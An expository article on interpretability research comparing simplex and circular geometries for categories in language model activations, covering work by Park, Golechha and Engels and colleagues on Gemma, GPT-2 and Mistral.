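# Categories as Simplices or Curved Manifolds in Language Model Activations

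## Categories, activations and the shapes they can form

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and each list marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The geometry of a category is the arrangement of the points that represent its values, such as the seven weekdays or the kinds of animal. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks work internally, have found two kinds of arrangement that seem hard to reconcile. In one, the values are the corners of a simplex, a generalization of the triangle to any number of dimensions, and no value lies between two others. In the other, the values lie along a curve, with weekdays and months on circles and numbers and years on bent lines.

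The difference matters in practice because researchers can alter a model's behaviour by shifting its internal vectors while it runs. The best path from the vector for Monday to the one for Thursday depends on what, if anything, lies between them.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the usual design as a running sum. The model first looks up a vector for each input token in a fixed table. Each layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention block adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on the vector itself. The word *March* enters with the same vector whether the sentence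 is about spring or about soldiers, but a few layers later the vectors can differ. The vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer is an activation. (Papers also say representation, hidden state or embedding.)

Only the last activation of the last token leads directly to the prediction. Every token y in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector γ(y), which stays the same whatever the text. If λ(x) is the final activation for the text x, the dot product λ(x) · γ(y) is the score of token y, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

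P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Suppose that after "The day before Wednesday is" the token *Tuesday* scores 3, *Monday* 1 and *Friday* 0, and that all other tokens score too low to matter. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A token scores high when its unembedding vector is long and points the same way as the activation. An exact formula therefore links geometry to behaviour at the last layer. Earlier layers have no such formula, because more computation lies between them and the output.

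### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space and combines them by addition. The standard example comes from 2013 word vectors, where *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*, as if adding one fixed vector turned any male word into its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the phrase, and counts two new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

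*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) defines a vector as representing a concept with two values if adding any positive multiple of it to the final activation makes the concept more probable and does not change the probability of any concept that can vary independently of it. For example, adding a vector that shifts the output from male to female should not also switch it from English to French. Such a direction is easy to find with word pairs. The one from male to female is parallel to the difference between the unembedding vectors of *queen* and *king*, after a suitable transformation.

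Categories with many values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, are harder to represent with a single direction. No word pairs with *sparrow* the way *queen* pairs with *king*, so there are no pairs to subtract. Two points always lie on a line, but placing four points on a line puts them in an order, and these classes have no natural order. Each value could have its own direction instead, but a direction has no length (any positive multiple serves equally well), so the distance between *mammal* and *bird* would be undefined. Park and colleagues give each direction a length, which makes a category a set of points with a definite shape.

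The hypothesis also has more than one reading, and a circle of weekdays contradicts only some of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split it into two claims, that each representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that a model's state is a sum of a small number of such representations at a time. A circle needs two dimensions, so it contradicts the first claim but not the idea that representations add. Lee and colleagues list circular weekdays and months as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis, on which *all* features are directions. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), thinks addition was always the important part. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and a feature grows more intense as its vector grows longer, however many dimensions it occupies.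 Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, also hold that linearity need not mean one dimension. On that reading, a model could represent weekdays on a circle or at the corners of a simplex and be linear either way, so the hypothesis alone cannot determine the shape.

### Unordered, ordinal and cyclic categories

Kinds of animal form an unordered category, since they can be listed in any order without losing information. Ages form an ordinal category, with a linear order in which 30 comes after 20 and before 40. Months form a cyclic category, whose order returns to its start. January comes before or after December only relative to a starting point, so ordering months on a cycle involves three at a time. For example, going forward from June, one reaches October before February. "Between" is also ambiguous on a cycle, because any third month lies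 between two given months in one direction or the other.

A model's activations need not reproduce these facts about the categories. Much text uses weekdays only as labels. To process "the museum is closed on Tuesdays", a model has to distinguish Tuesday from the other six days, but the order of the week hardly matters. To complete "three days after Tuesday is", it needs the order. A model can therefore benefit both from keeping its activations for all seven days well apart and from keeping those for neighbouring days close together.

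### The shapes

A model's activation for Tuesday varies slightly with the sentence that mentions it, so researchers often average the activations over many prompts. This average is Tuesday's centroid. Most statements about the shape of a category, such as the days of the week, describe the shape formed by its centroids.

The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all weighted averages of those points, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For nails in a board, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, a solid with flat sides such as a cube or a pyramid.

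A simplex is a polytope whose n corners span n − 1 dimensions, the most that n points can span. Two points make a segment, three a triangle, and four a tetrahedron. A square is not a simplex, because its four corners span only two dimensions. Every point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way. This is not true of a square, whose centre is halfway between each pair of opposite corners. A simplex is regular if all its corners are equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle.

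A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape that looks straight or flat close up. Most manifolds in this subject are curves, either closed like a circle or open like an arc. Infinitely many curves pass through any seven separate points, so saying that the seven days of the week lie on a circle is a claim about their order and spacing, and often about the stretches of the circle between them.

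Principal components and the Gram matrix help people see shapes in thousands of dimensions. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most, in decreasing order. For a cloud shaped like a flattened cigar, they run along its length, then its width, then its thickness. Plots usually show only two or three components. Olah warns against treating the others as noise, since they may be necessary to keep points the right distance apart. The Gram matrix is the table of dot products between all pairs of points, and it determines their shape up to rotation and reflection. The squared distance between u and v is u·u + v·v − 2u·v, so every distance can be calculated from the matrix.

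### The week as a heptagon and as a simplex

Seven weekdays spaced evenly in order around a circle of radius 1 form the corners of a regular heptagon in a plane. The distance between two days m steps apart is 2 sin(180° × m/7).

Each weekday can instead have its own axis, with Monday at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), Tuesday at (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. All pairs of days are then equally far apart. The coordinates of each point add up to 1, which removes one dimension, so the days are the corners of a regular simplex in six dimensions. The table compares the two shapes, both centred at the origin and scaled so that every corner is at distance 1 from it.

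| | Regular heptagon | Regular simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2 | 6 |
| Distance from Monday to Tuesday | 0.87 | 1.53 |
| Distance from Monday to Wednesday | 1.56 | 1.53 |
| Distance from Monday to Thursday | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Dot product of Monday and Tuesday | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| Dot product of Monday and Thursday | −0.90 | −0.17 |
| Share of variance in the first two principal components | 100% | 33% |

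On the heptagon, Monday is nearer to Tuesday than to Thursday, so one could recover the order of the week from the distances alone. In the regular simplex, every pair of days is the same distance apart, so the order cannot be recovered this way, and swapping any two days leaves the Gram matrix unchanged.

Real centroids can resemble both ideals without matching either exactly. Any seven points that span six dimensions are the corners of a simplex, though it may be very uneven. If the points vary a lot in two of those dimensions and only slightly in the other four, a plot of the first two principal components may show a near-perfect heptagon even though the points form a simplex. Whether to describe them as a simplex or a circle therefore depends partly on how much the other four dimensions matter.

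Distances also depend on the choice of coordinates, which the model's output does not determine. Park and colleagues point out that one can add the same vector to all the unembedding vectors, multiply them by any invertible matrix, and apply the inverse transpose of that matrix to the activations without changing any probabilities. This keeps straight lines straight and preserves the number of dimensions, but Yao and colleagues stress that it does not preserve angles or lengths. A circle can become a long ellipse, and a regular simplex can become an irregular one. Because any irregular simplex is regular in some coordinates, calling a simplex regular means little without specifying the coordinates. Park and colleagues use whitening, a change of coordinates after which the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary vary equally in every direction.

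Straight paths distinguish the two shapes more clearly. In the heptagon, the straight line from Monday to Thursday crosses the interior, and its midpoint is closer to Tuesday and Wednesday (0.81 from each) than to Monday and Thursday (0.97 from each). In the regular simplex, the same line is an edge. Its midpoint is 0.76 from Monday and Thursday and 1.32 from each of the other five days, so the path never comes close to a third day.

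The two shapes predict different outputs after the softmax. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the final activations for the seven days have the same arrangement as the seven unembedding vectors, that the activations have length 10 and the unembedding vectors length 1, and that the vocabulary holds only weekdays. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday on the heptagon, Tuesday and Wednesday get about 40 per cent each, and Monday and Thursday about 9 per cent each. At the midpoint in the simplex, Monday and Thursday get just under 50 per cent each and the other days almost nothing. On the heptagon, a path from Monday to Thursday has to follow the circle rather than the straight line to pass through the Tuesday and Wednesday activations at their full length.

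A point between two categories may mean different things on a circle and on a simplex. If the circle is a true continuum, the arc from Tuesday to Wednesday naturally represents the passing of time. Olah's example is "midnight on Tuesday": if a model places it between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation. On an edge of a simplex, the natural reading is a blend, such as even odds between two days, which doesn't correspond to any day or hour. For categories such as dog breed, where exactly one value applies at a time, Engels and colleagues regard the simplex as reducible, which means that it breaks down into simpler features that never occur together.

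A gap between the points could also contain no activations from ordinary sentences but still matter to the model's output. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the information a model's activations contain and the information the model uses to produce its output. Perhaps no ordinary sentence produces an activation halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but an experimenter can still put one there and see how it affects the output.

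## Unordered categories as corners of a simplex

The case for simplices rests mainly on work by Park and colleagues. They first specify how adding a vector to a model's final activation should change the output, then derive what the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish must look like. They look for those vectors in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,048-dimensional final activations and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

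### Choosing the coordinates

The model's probabilities do not fix the coordinates, so Park and colleagues have to choose them based on pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language. They call such concepts causally separable. A causal inner product is a dot product under which the directions of any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular.

They estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

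g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here E[γ] is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. Subtracting the average centres the vectors on the origin. Whitening then shrinks the directions in which they vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. If the vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one principal component and 0.5 along another, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.5. Once the activations are in matching coordinates, a single vector can represent a concept among both activations and unembedding vectors.

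The justification for whitening rests on an assumption from the group's earlier work that a randomly drawn vocabulary token's values on two separable concepts are statistically independent. Whitening removes correlations across the vocabulary, so concepts that vary independently there have perpendicular directions afterward.

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists three properties that hold for any set of points whitened with its own covariance. The points average to zero, they vary equally in every direction, and their mean squared length equals the number of dimensions. A typical whitened token vector in Gemma-2B is therefore about 45 units long, the square root of 2,048, regardless of what the model has learned.

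### From a direction to a vector

A linear representation, as defined so far, must not disturb concepts that vary independently of it. For hierarchies, Park and colleagues also require that adding a concept's vector leave subordinate concepts unchanged. Let Y(w) be the set of tokens with the attribute w, so that Y(mammal) contains *dog*, *cats* and *Tiger*. A value z is subordinate to w if Y(z) lies inside Y(w), as Y(mammal) lies inside Y(animal). The choice between mammal and bird is likewise subordinate to being an animal. A vector for *animal* should make animal words more probable without making mammal words more probable relative to bird words, or it would represent some blend of animal and mammal.

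The stricter rule has a strong consequence. Adding a vector v to the activation raises the score of each token y by v · g(y). It changes the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of *dog* and *cat* by v · (g(dog) − g(cat)). That ratio must stay the same, because the choice between two animals is subordinate to being an animal. So *dog* and *cat* have the same dot product with v, and so do any other two animal words. The same argument applies to two words that are not animals, such as *flower* and *car*. Only the ratio between an animal word and any other word may change, and it has to rise. With a suitable choice of origin, a v of length 1 satisfies:

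v · g(y) = b if y is in Y(animal), and v · g(y) = 0 otherwise, for some b > 0.

Across the whole vocabulary, the dot product with v takes only two values. All animal words share the same value, so none counts as more of an animal than another. Training is unlikely to produce such exact values, and Park and colleagues expect the dot products of animal words to scatter around b, with a variance small compared with b.

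The vector representation of *animal*, written ℓ(animal), is v scaled to length b. Because these vectors have lengths as well as directions, we can subtract them. The difference ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal) is the direction that shifts the output from mammals to birds.

Under the causal inner product, the vectors also reflect the hierarchy. The vector for mammals, ℓ(mammal), is ℓ(animal) plus a vector perpendicular to it. The direction from mammal to bird is perpendicular to both ℓ(animal) and the direction from plant to animal. Park and colleagues call this hierarchical orthogonality.

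### The simplex theorem

The representation of a category is then the convex hull of the vectors for its values, which is always a polytope. This definition covers any list of values, even {dog, sandwich, running}, an example from Park and colleagues. They reserve the simplex for what they call natural concepts, where some activation produces each possible probability distribution over the values. If a natural concept has k mutually exclusive values, their vectors are the corners of a simplex with k − 1 dimensions.

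The proof begins with three values, say mammal, bird and fish. A model that can produce every distribution can make fish more probable without changing the ratio of mammals to birds. If the three vectors lay on one line, any movement along it would change that ratio, so the vectors form a triangle. Moving towards the fish corner at right angles to the opposite side raises the probability of fish and keeps the ratio fixed. For more values, the same argument applies to each corner and the flat face formed by all the others.

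This theorem was in the main text of the first version, released in 2024, but had moved to an appendix by the time the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. The conference abstract and slides by Park and colleagues mention only polytopes.

If exact vectors exist for values that exclude one another, the vectors form a simplex even without the condition about producing every distribution. Suppose some combination p ℓ(mammal) + q ℓ(bird) + r ℓ(fish) equals zero, and take its dot product with the unembedding vector of any mammal word. The bird and fish terms vanish because that word's vector has dot product zero with ℓ(bird) and ℓ(fish). The mammal term is p times a positive number, so p must be zero. The same argument with bird and fish words shows that q and r are zero. The three vectors are therefore linearly independent, so their tips cannot lie on a line.

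*Dog*, *sandwich* and *running* would also form a simplex if each had an exact vector, because that argument does not depend on biology. The shape alone therefore does not distinguish a natural category from an arbitrary one.

### Measurements in Gemma-2B

To test the theory on many categories, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that sorts English words into groups of synonyms and places each group under a more general one. For each group, the set Y(w) contains the group's own words and those of every group below it. Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only the groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups.

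Park and colleagues estimated each group's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for separating classes, because individual words scattered widely around the simple average of the group's whitened tokens. The variant multiplies this average by the inverse of the covariance within the group, which favours directions along which the group's words vary little. They then set the vector's length to the average projection of the group's words onto its direction.

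They fitted each vector to part of the group's words (80 per cent in the first version, 70 per cent later) and tested it on the rest. A perfect vector would give every held-out word a projection of 1, in units of the vector's length, and every word outside the group a projection of 0. For most noun groups, the held-out words separated clearly from random words, and the same was true of verbs. The noun results also held in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta. A vector fitted to some mammal words thus also separates other mammal words from random words, which is evidence that the model's geometry reflects the category.

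The pictures of simplices come from a separate test. WordNet divides animals into unfamiliar classes such as chordates, so Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 for lists of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and checked them by hand. They projected the vocabulary onto the three-dimensional space spanned by the mammal, bird and fish vectors. The words of each class gathered near one corner of a triangle, the triangle was perpendicular to the animal vector, and most other words stayed near the origin. Adding reptiles in a second plot produced a tetrahedron. These plots are weaker evidence than the checks on unseen words, because their axes come from vectors fitted to the same words they display.

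Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector to a final activation changes the difference between two tokens' scores. The vector represents a contrast between two parent groups and is scaled to length 1. The table gives the average change and its standard deviation over many pairs of tokens.

| Contrast added | Change for that contrast | Contrast within one of its values | Change for the inner contrast |
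|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The balance between mammals and reptiles barely moves on average, but a shift of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds of a particular mammal against a particular reptile by more than three. These numbers also don't measure text that the model has written. At the last layer, the change in a score difference is the dot product of the added vector and the difference between two unembedding vectors, so it is the same for every prompt. The added vectors were again fitted to the full word lists.

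These results depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues centred the unembedding vectors without whitening them, the perpendicular relations between parents and children disappeared. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports a related failure in a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. When its input was the unwhitened unembedding matrix, the directions it learned had no coherent meaning.

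The method works only at the final layer because whitening needs the unembedding vectors as a reference. Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem, and one fixed vector per concept may not be enough there. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the prompt changed, for example from naming a concept to asking about its sensory properties. Each word moved in its own direction and by its own amount. Across models and layers, the most common direction of movement accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance.

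Even at the final layer, straight lines and right angles may not fully describe the geometry. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the simplex theorem paper, treats two activations as close if they lead to similar outputs. It finds that no flat geometry fully captures this closeness, because two activations have two natural midpoints. The first is the average of the activations, which favours outputs that suit both. In an image model, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" makes a picture of a black-and-white dog more probable than it is at either end. The second comes from averaging the expected unembedding vectors, where each is the average of all tokens' vectors weighted by the model's probabilities. This midpoint keeps some probability on the outputs of each activation. An expected unembedding vector always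 lies inside the convex hull of the vocabulary's vectors, but that polytope exists for any softmax model and reveals nothing about particular categories.

### Random categories form simplices too

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on five made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things. The plots showed a simplex much like the one for animals. They then went back to the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. They again found a simplex, so training can't explain the shape.

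A small example shows why. Take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, and suppose that whitening has made their vectors perpendicular and of length 1 (centring would cost one dimension, which does not matter here). Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that d, e and f are "rubes". Bleggs come in three kinds, so that a is a "lant", b a "nant" and c a "blip". The words are meaningless and the sorting is arbitrary. By the rule that fixes lengths, the vectors are:

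ℓ(blegg) = (a + b + c)/3, ℓ(rube) = (d + e + f)/3, ℓ(lant) = a, ℓ(nant) = b, ℓ(blip) = c

(The plain sum a + b + c points the same way as ℓ(blegg) but is too long.) All the predictions for real hierarchies now hold exactly:

- ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- ℓ(blegg) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0
- (ℓ(blegg) − ℓ(rube)) · (ℓ(lant) − ℓ(nant)) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The three kinds of blegg also form an equilateral triangle with sides of length √2.

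Gemma-2B has 125 times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular, but it makes most pairs nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random unit vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 2,048 dimensions that is 0.022, so the angle between them is typically within about a degree of 90. Made-up hierarchies therefore satisfy the same equations up to small errors.

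Polytopes arise just as easily by chance. The convex hull of five points has at most four dimensions, so it has no volume in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a random sixth point has zero probability of landing in it. It would take more than 10^300 random points before they began to fall inside one another's hull. It is therefore unsurprising that no kind of animal lies "between" the others, since the same is true of any handful of random vectors. The abstract of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the polytope and orthogonality results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

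In the same paper, joy and sadness came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This objection seems weaker than the one from nonsense categories (and whether emotions are an unordered category is disputed). In the theory, ℓ(joy) separates joyful words from all other words, so a sad word and a word for furniture should both have a projection of zero onto it. The difference ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness) expresses the opposition, since joyful and sad words lie on opposite sides along it. Lant and nant also exclude each other and have perpendicular vectors.

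### What the controls rule out

In the later version of their paper, Park and colleagues report several controls relevant to these objections. The results are given as cosine similarities, each the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1.

One control replaces a group's true parent with a random group. The cosine between ℓ(parent) and ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent) is near zero for true parents but far from zero for random ones, so the result does not follow merely from almost all vectors being perpendicular. If ℓ(child) and ℓ(parent) were perpendicular, the dot product ℓ(parent) · (ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent)) would be minus the squared length of ℓ(parent), which is not small. For this dot product to be near zero, ℓ(parent) · ℓ(child) must be close to the squared length of ℓ(parent).

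Set inclusion alone can produce that overlap. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which destroys all meaning but leaves every list of words intact, and the cosines stayed near zero. They explain this in their appendix with an example almost identical to the bleggs. Let the child be {dog, sandwich, running} and let the parent add *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. Suppose the token vectors are random, and so nearly perpendicular, with squared length d, and represent the child and the parent by the averages of their words' vectors. If the parent has N words, its average has squared length of about d/N. Its dot product with the child's average is also about d/N, because every word of the child is also a word of the parent. The difference between the two averages is therefore nearly perpendicular to the parent's average, whatever the words mean.

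To break the inclusion, Park and colleagues drew a separate random 70 per cent of the words for each group, so only about 70 per cent of the child's words also appeared in the parent's sample. With shuffled vectors, the dot product of child and parent drops to 0.7 d/N, where N is the size of the parent's sample, while the parent's squared length is still d/N. The cosine should be about −0.24 if the child has half as many words as the parent and −0.19 if it has a third as many. The shuffled vectors gave cosines of roughly −0.2, nine times the typical value for random vectors. With the real vectors, the cosines stayed close to zero.

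This is good evidence that trained models encode something about the hierarchy. It means mammal words missing from the sample for *animal* still project onto the animal vector about as far as the sampled words do. The test on unseen words showed much the same thing. Hierarchical orthogonality may therefore be another consequence of related words sharing a direction rather than a separate discovery.

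Shuffling also makes siblings, the vectors for groups with a common parent such as mammal and bird, nearly perpendicular. In the real model, their cosines are clearly positive, and a chart of all the cosines resembles a chart of distances in WordNet. Park and colleagues present this similarity as a consequence of the theory, since mammal and bird both contain ℓ(animal). But lant and nant both contain ℓ(blegg) and are still exactly perpendicular, because the shared part contributes 1/3 to their dot product and the remainders contribute −1/3. The similarity of siblings is therefore an additional property of the model, since it doesn't follow from the equations or appear with random vectors.

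These controls don't show that the simplex is learned, because they compare angles between parents, children and siblings. The averages of any few groups of vectors, shuffled or not, are in general position and so form the corners of a simplex. The objection by Golechha and colleagues therefore holds against the simplex as evidence of learned structure, but not against the similarity of siblings or the orthogonality found on independently drawn words.

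### Equal distances and neural collapse

In its weak form, the claim that the values form a simplex means only that the corners are affinely independent, so no corner lies in the flat space through the others. The strong form adds that the simplex is also regular, meaning that every pair of corners is the same distance apart.

Park and colleagues' theorem supports only the weak claim, which is true of almost any set of points with at most one more point than there are dimensions. The weak claim can hold even for weekdays that lie almost on a circle.

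The strong claim rules out a circle, but a regular simplex is not evidence that the categories are meaningful. Whitened token vectors in Gemma-2B have a typical length of 45. The average of 100 random ones has a length of about 4.5, and two such averages are about 6.4 apart. These distances vary by only about 1 per cent because random directions are so close to perpendicular, so random categories of equal size form an almost regular simplex. Random categories of unequal size form a less regular one, since the average of 50 random token vectors is about three times as long as the average of 500. Real categories could well form a less regular simplex than random ones, for instance if reptiles were closer to amphibians than to mammals.

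The result depends heavily on which vectors are used for whitening. Park and colleagues use the whole vocabulary, so a single category can still be irregular. Whitening a category's n centroids by their own covariance would make them a regular simplex whenever they span n − 1 dimensions, even if they started out almost on a circle. This follows from the properties listed in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*. Supporting the strong claim would therefore require measuring the distances in coordinates chosen independently of the category and comparing them with those for shuffled words.

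Work on image classifiers that predates the work on language models gives a better reason to expect training to produce regular simplices. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers long after they labelled every training image correctly. The final activations for images of the same class contracted towards their centroid. Measured from their common average, the centroids became equally long and equally far apart, and each class's output vector lined up with its centroid. The researchers called this neural collapse.

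A regular simplex places vectors of equal length as far apart, on average, as they can be. For K vectors of length 1, the squared length of their sum is K plus the dot products of all ordered pairs of different vectors, and it cannot be negative. There are K(K − 1) such pairs, so their average dot product cannot be less than −1/(K − 1). In a regular simplex centred at the origin, every pair has exactly this value. For seven classes, such as weekdays with no order, it is −0.17. A classifier lowers its loss by giving the right class a high score and the wrong ones low scores. If its vectors have limited length and nothing favours one pair of classes over another, its loss is lowest when it pushes all the vectors equally far apart.

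That reasoning assumes that each input has one correct label, that the classes are equally common, that the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions, and that training continues almost to zero loss. Language modelling meets none of these conditions. Many tokens can follow the same text, and some are far more common than others. Gemma-2B's activations have 2,048 dimensions, where at most 2,049 points can be equally far apart, so its vocabulary as a whole cannot form a regular simplex.

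Later work has looked for weaker forms of collapse in next-token prediction. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained language models of various sizes on simple stories and found that larger and longer-trained models came closer to some of the properties of neural collapse. Because there were more tokens than dimensions, they had to measure how evenly the centroids spread out rather than whether the centroids formed a simplex. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analysed a simplified model in which the activation for each context can be optimised freely. Contexts that can be followed by the same set of tokens collapse together, but only within a certain subspace. The rest of the geometry reflects how often each token follows each context.

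On this account, the more interchangeable a category's values are in text, the closer they would come to forming a regular simplex. Weekdays, for example, are nearly interchangeable when they serve only as labels.

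## Weekdays and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues found the weekdays arranged in calendar order around a circle in both GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and Mistral 7B, a larger open model. Months formed a circle too. If weekdays were fully interchangeable in text, one would expect them to form a regular simplex instead. Because a plot of two unrelated features can also look meaningful, the group first defined what would make a circle a single unit of representation.

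### Irreducible features

In their definitions, a feature is a function f that assigns a point in a low-dimensional space to every input in some set. A weekday feature, for example, assigns a point to every weekday token. Over many texts, these points have a probability distribution. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the space splits its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

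- The feature is separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
- The feature is a mixture: b is exactly zero for some share of the inputs, and the remaining inputs have a distribution that does not overlap with the first. The two groups then describe different things that never occur together.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation makes it separable or a mixture. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (a point at the far right can have only one height) and no straight line passes through more than two of its points.

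Engels and colleagues give a one-hot code on a simplex as an example of a mixture. A one-hot code gives each value its own axis. For weekdays, the Monday coordinate is zero on every day except Monday, when the other six coordinates are zero. "Monday or not" is therefore a feature of its own. This definition treats a simplex as several simpler features and a circle as a single feature, which is the distinction in dispute.

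Read strictly, the definition makes any seven exact points a mixture, because a line through two corners of a heptagon already gives a coordinate that is zero on two of the days. Real activations also scatter, so few features would meet either condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b), where the minimum is over all rotations.

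I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that a reveals about b. It is zero for a separable feature. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f(t) + c| < ε √E[(v · f(t) + c)²] ), where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c.

Here t is a random text on which the feature is active. v and c define a thin band across the cloud of points, and the mixture index is the largest share of the points that any such band can contain. The band's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its middle. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

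### The same points with two different scores

A calculation not in the paper shows how much the mixture index depends on the space where it is measured. It uses seven equally frequent points, one for each weekday, and a very narrow band.

If the points are the corners of a regular heptagon and the space is its plane, the band is a thin strip around a line. A line passes through at most two corners, so the index is 2/7, or 0.29. (With ε = 0.1 the strip is still too thin to hold three corners. A continuous, evenly filled ring would score about 0.22.)

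For any seven affinely independent points in six dimensions, the band is a thin slab around a five-dimensional flat space. Any six of the points lie in such a space, so a slab can contain all six. It cannot contain all seven if ε is below 1, because the points cannot all be closer to the slab's middle than their root-mean-square distance from it. The index is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86.

The simplex need not be regular. Suppose the weekday centroids form a near-perfect heptagon in two dimensions and differ by tiny amounts in four others. They score 2/7 in the plane, like a circle, and 6/7 in all six dimensions, like a one-hot code, so the result depends on the subspace examined. The small size of the four extra dimensions doesn't affect the index, because the width of the band shrinks along with the spread of the points.

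Noise could bring the score for real weekdays well below 6/7 in six dimensions. With ε = 0.1, a band that contains the other six days but not Monday extends on each side by only 4 per cent of Monday's distance from those six. If activations for the same day scatter by more than that, many fall outside the band and the score drops.

Engels and colleagues measured both indices only in planes, to keep the computation manageable. Their low mixture index for weekdays therefore describes only certain two-dimensional projections, and even a regular simplex with seven corners has a projection in which those corners form a regular heptagon.

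The order of the days is better evidence. Seven points can sit on a circle in 360 orders, if the starting point and direction don't matter, and twelve points in about 20 million. A simplex with no information about the calendar would be very unlikely to show the months in order in one of its first few principal planes. The nonsense categories that reproduced Park and colleagues' simplex had no comparable order to recover.

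### How the circles came to light

The search began with the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Training penalises an autoencoder both for errors in the activations it rebuilds and for using many directions at once. Two perpendicular directions can describe any point in a circle's plane, but nearly every point needs both. An autoencoder with a larger dictionary gets a lower penalty by learning many directions spread around the circle, because each input then needs only a few of them. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity. Engels and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that an autoencoder spreads its directions this way, and that clustering the directions recovered two circles hidden in ten dimensions.

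They then applied the method to real models, first grouping dictionary directions by cosine similarity. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, this sorted about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters. Next, they rebuilt the model's activations using only the directions in one cluster, leaving out tokens where none of those directions was active. Finally, they plotted the principal components of the rebuilt activations and calculated both indices.

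This procedure uses no calendar labels. In GPT-2 it produced circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. It found weekdays and months again in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Mistral's plots also had a group of points for "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and points for the seasons among the months, with "winter" between December and January.

However, the evidence for a circle comes from the plots, because clustering by cosine similarity doesn't itself favour circles. Seven directions that share a large "weekday" component would be similar enough to cluster even if their remaining parts formed a regular simplex.

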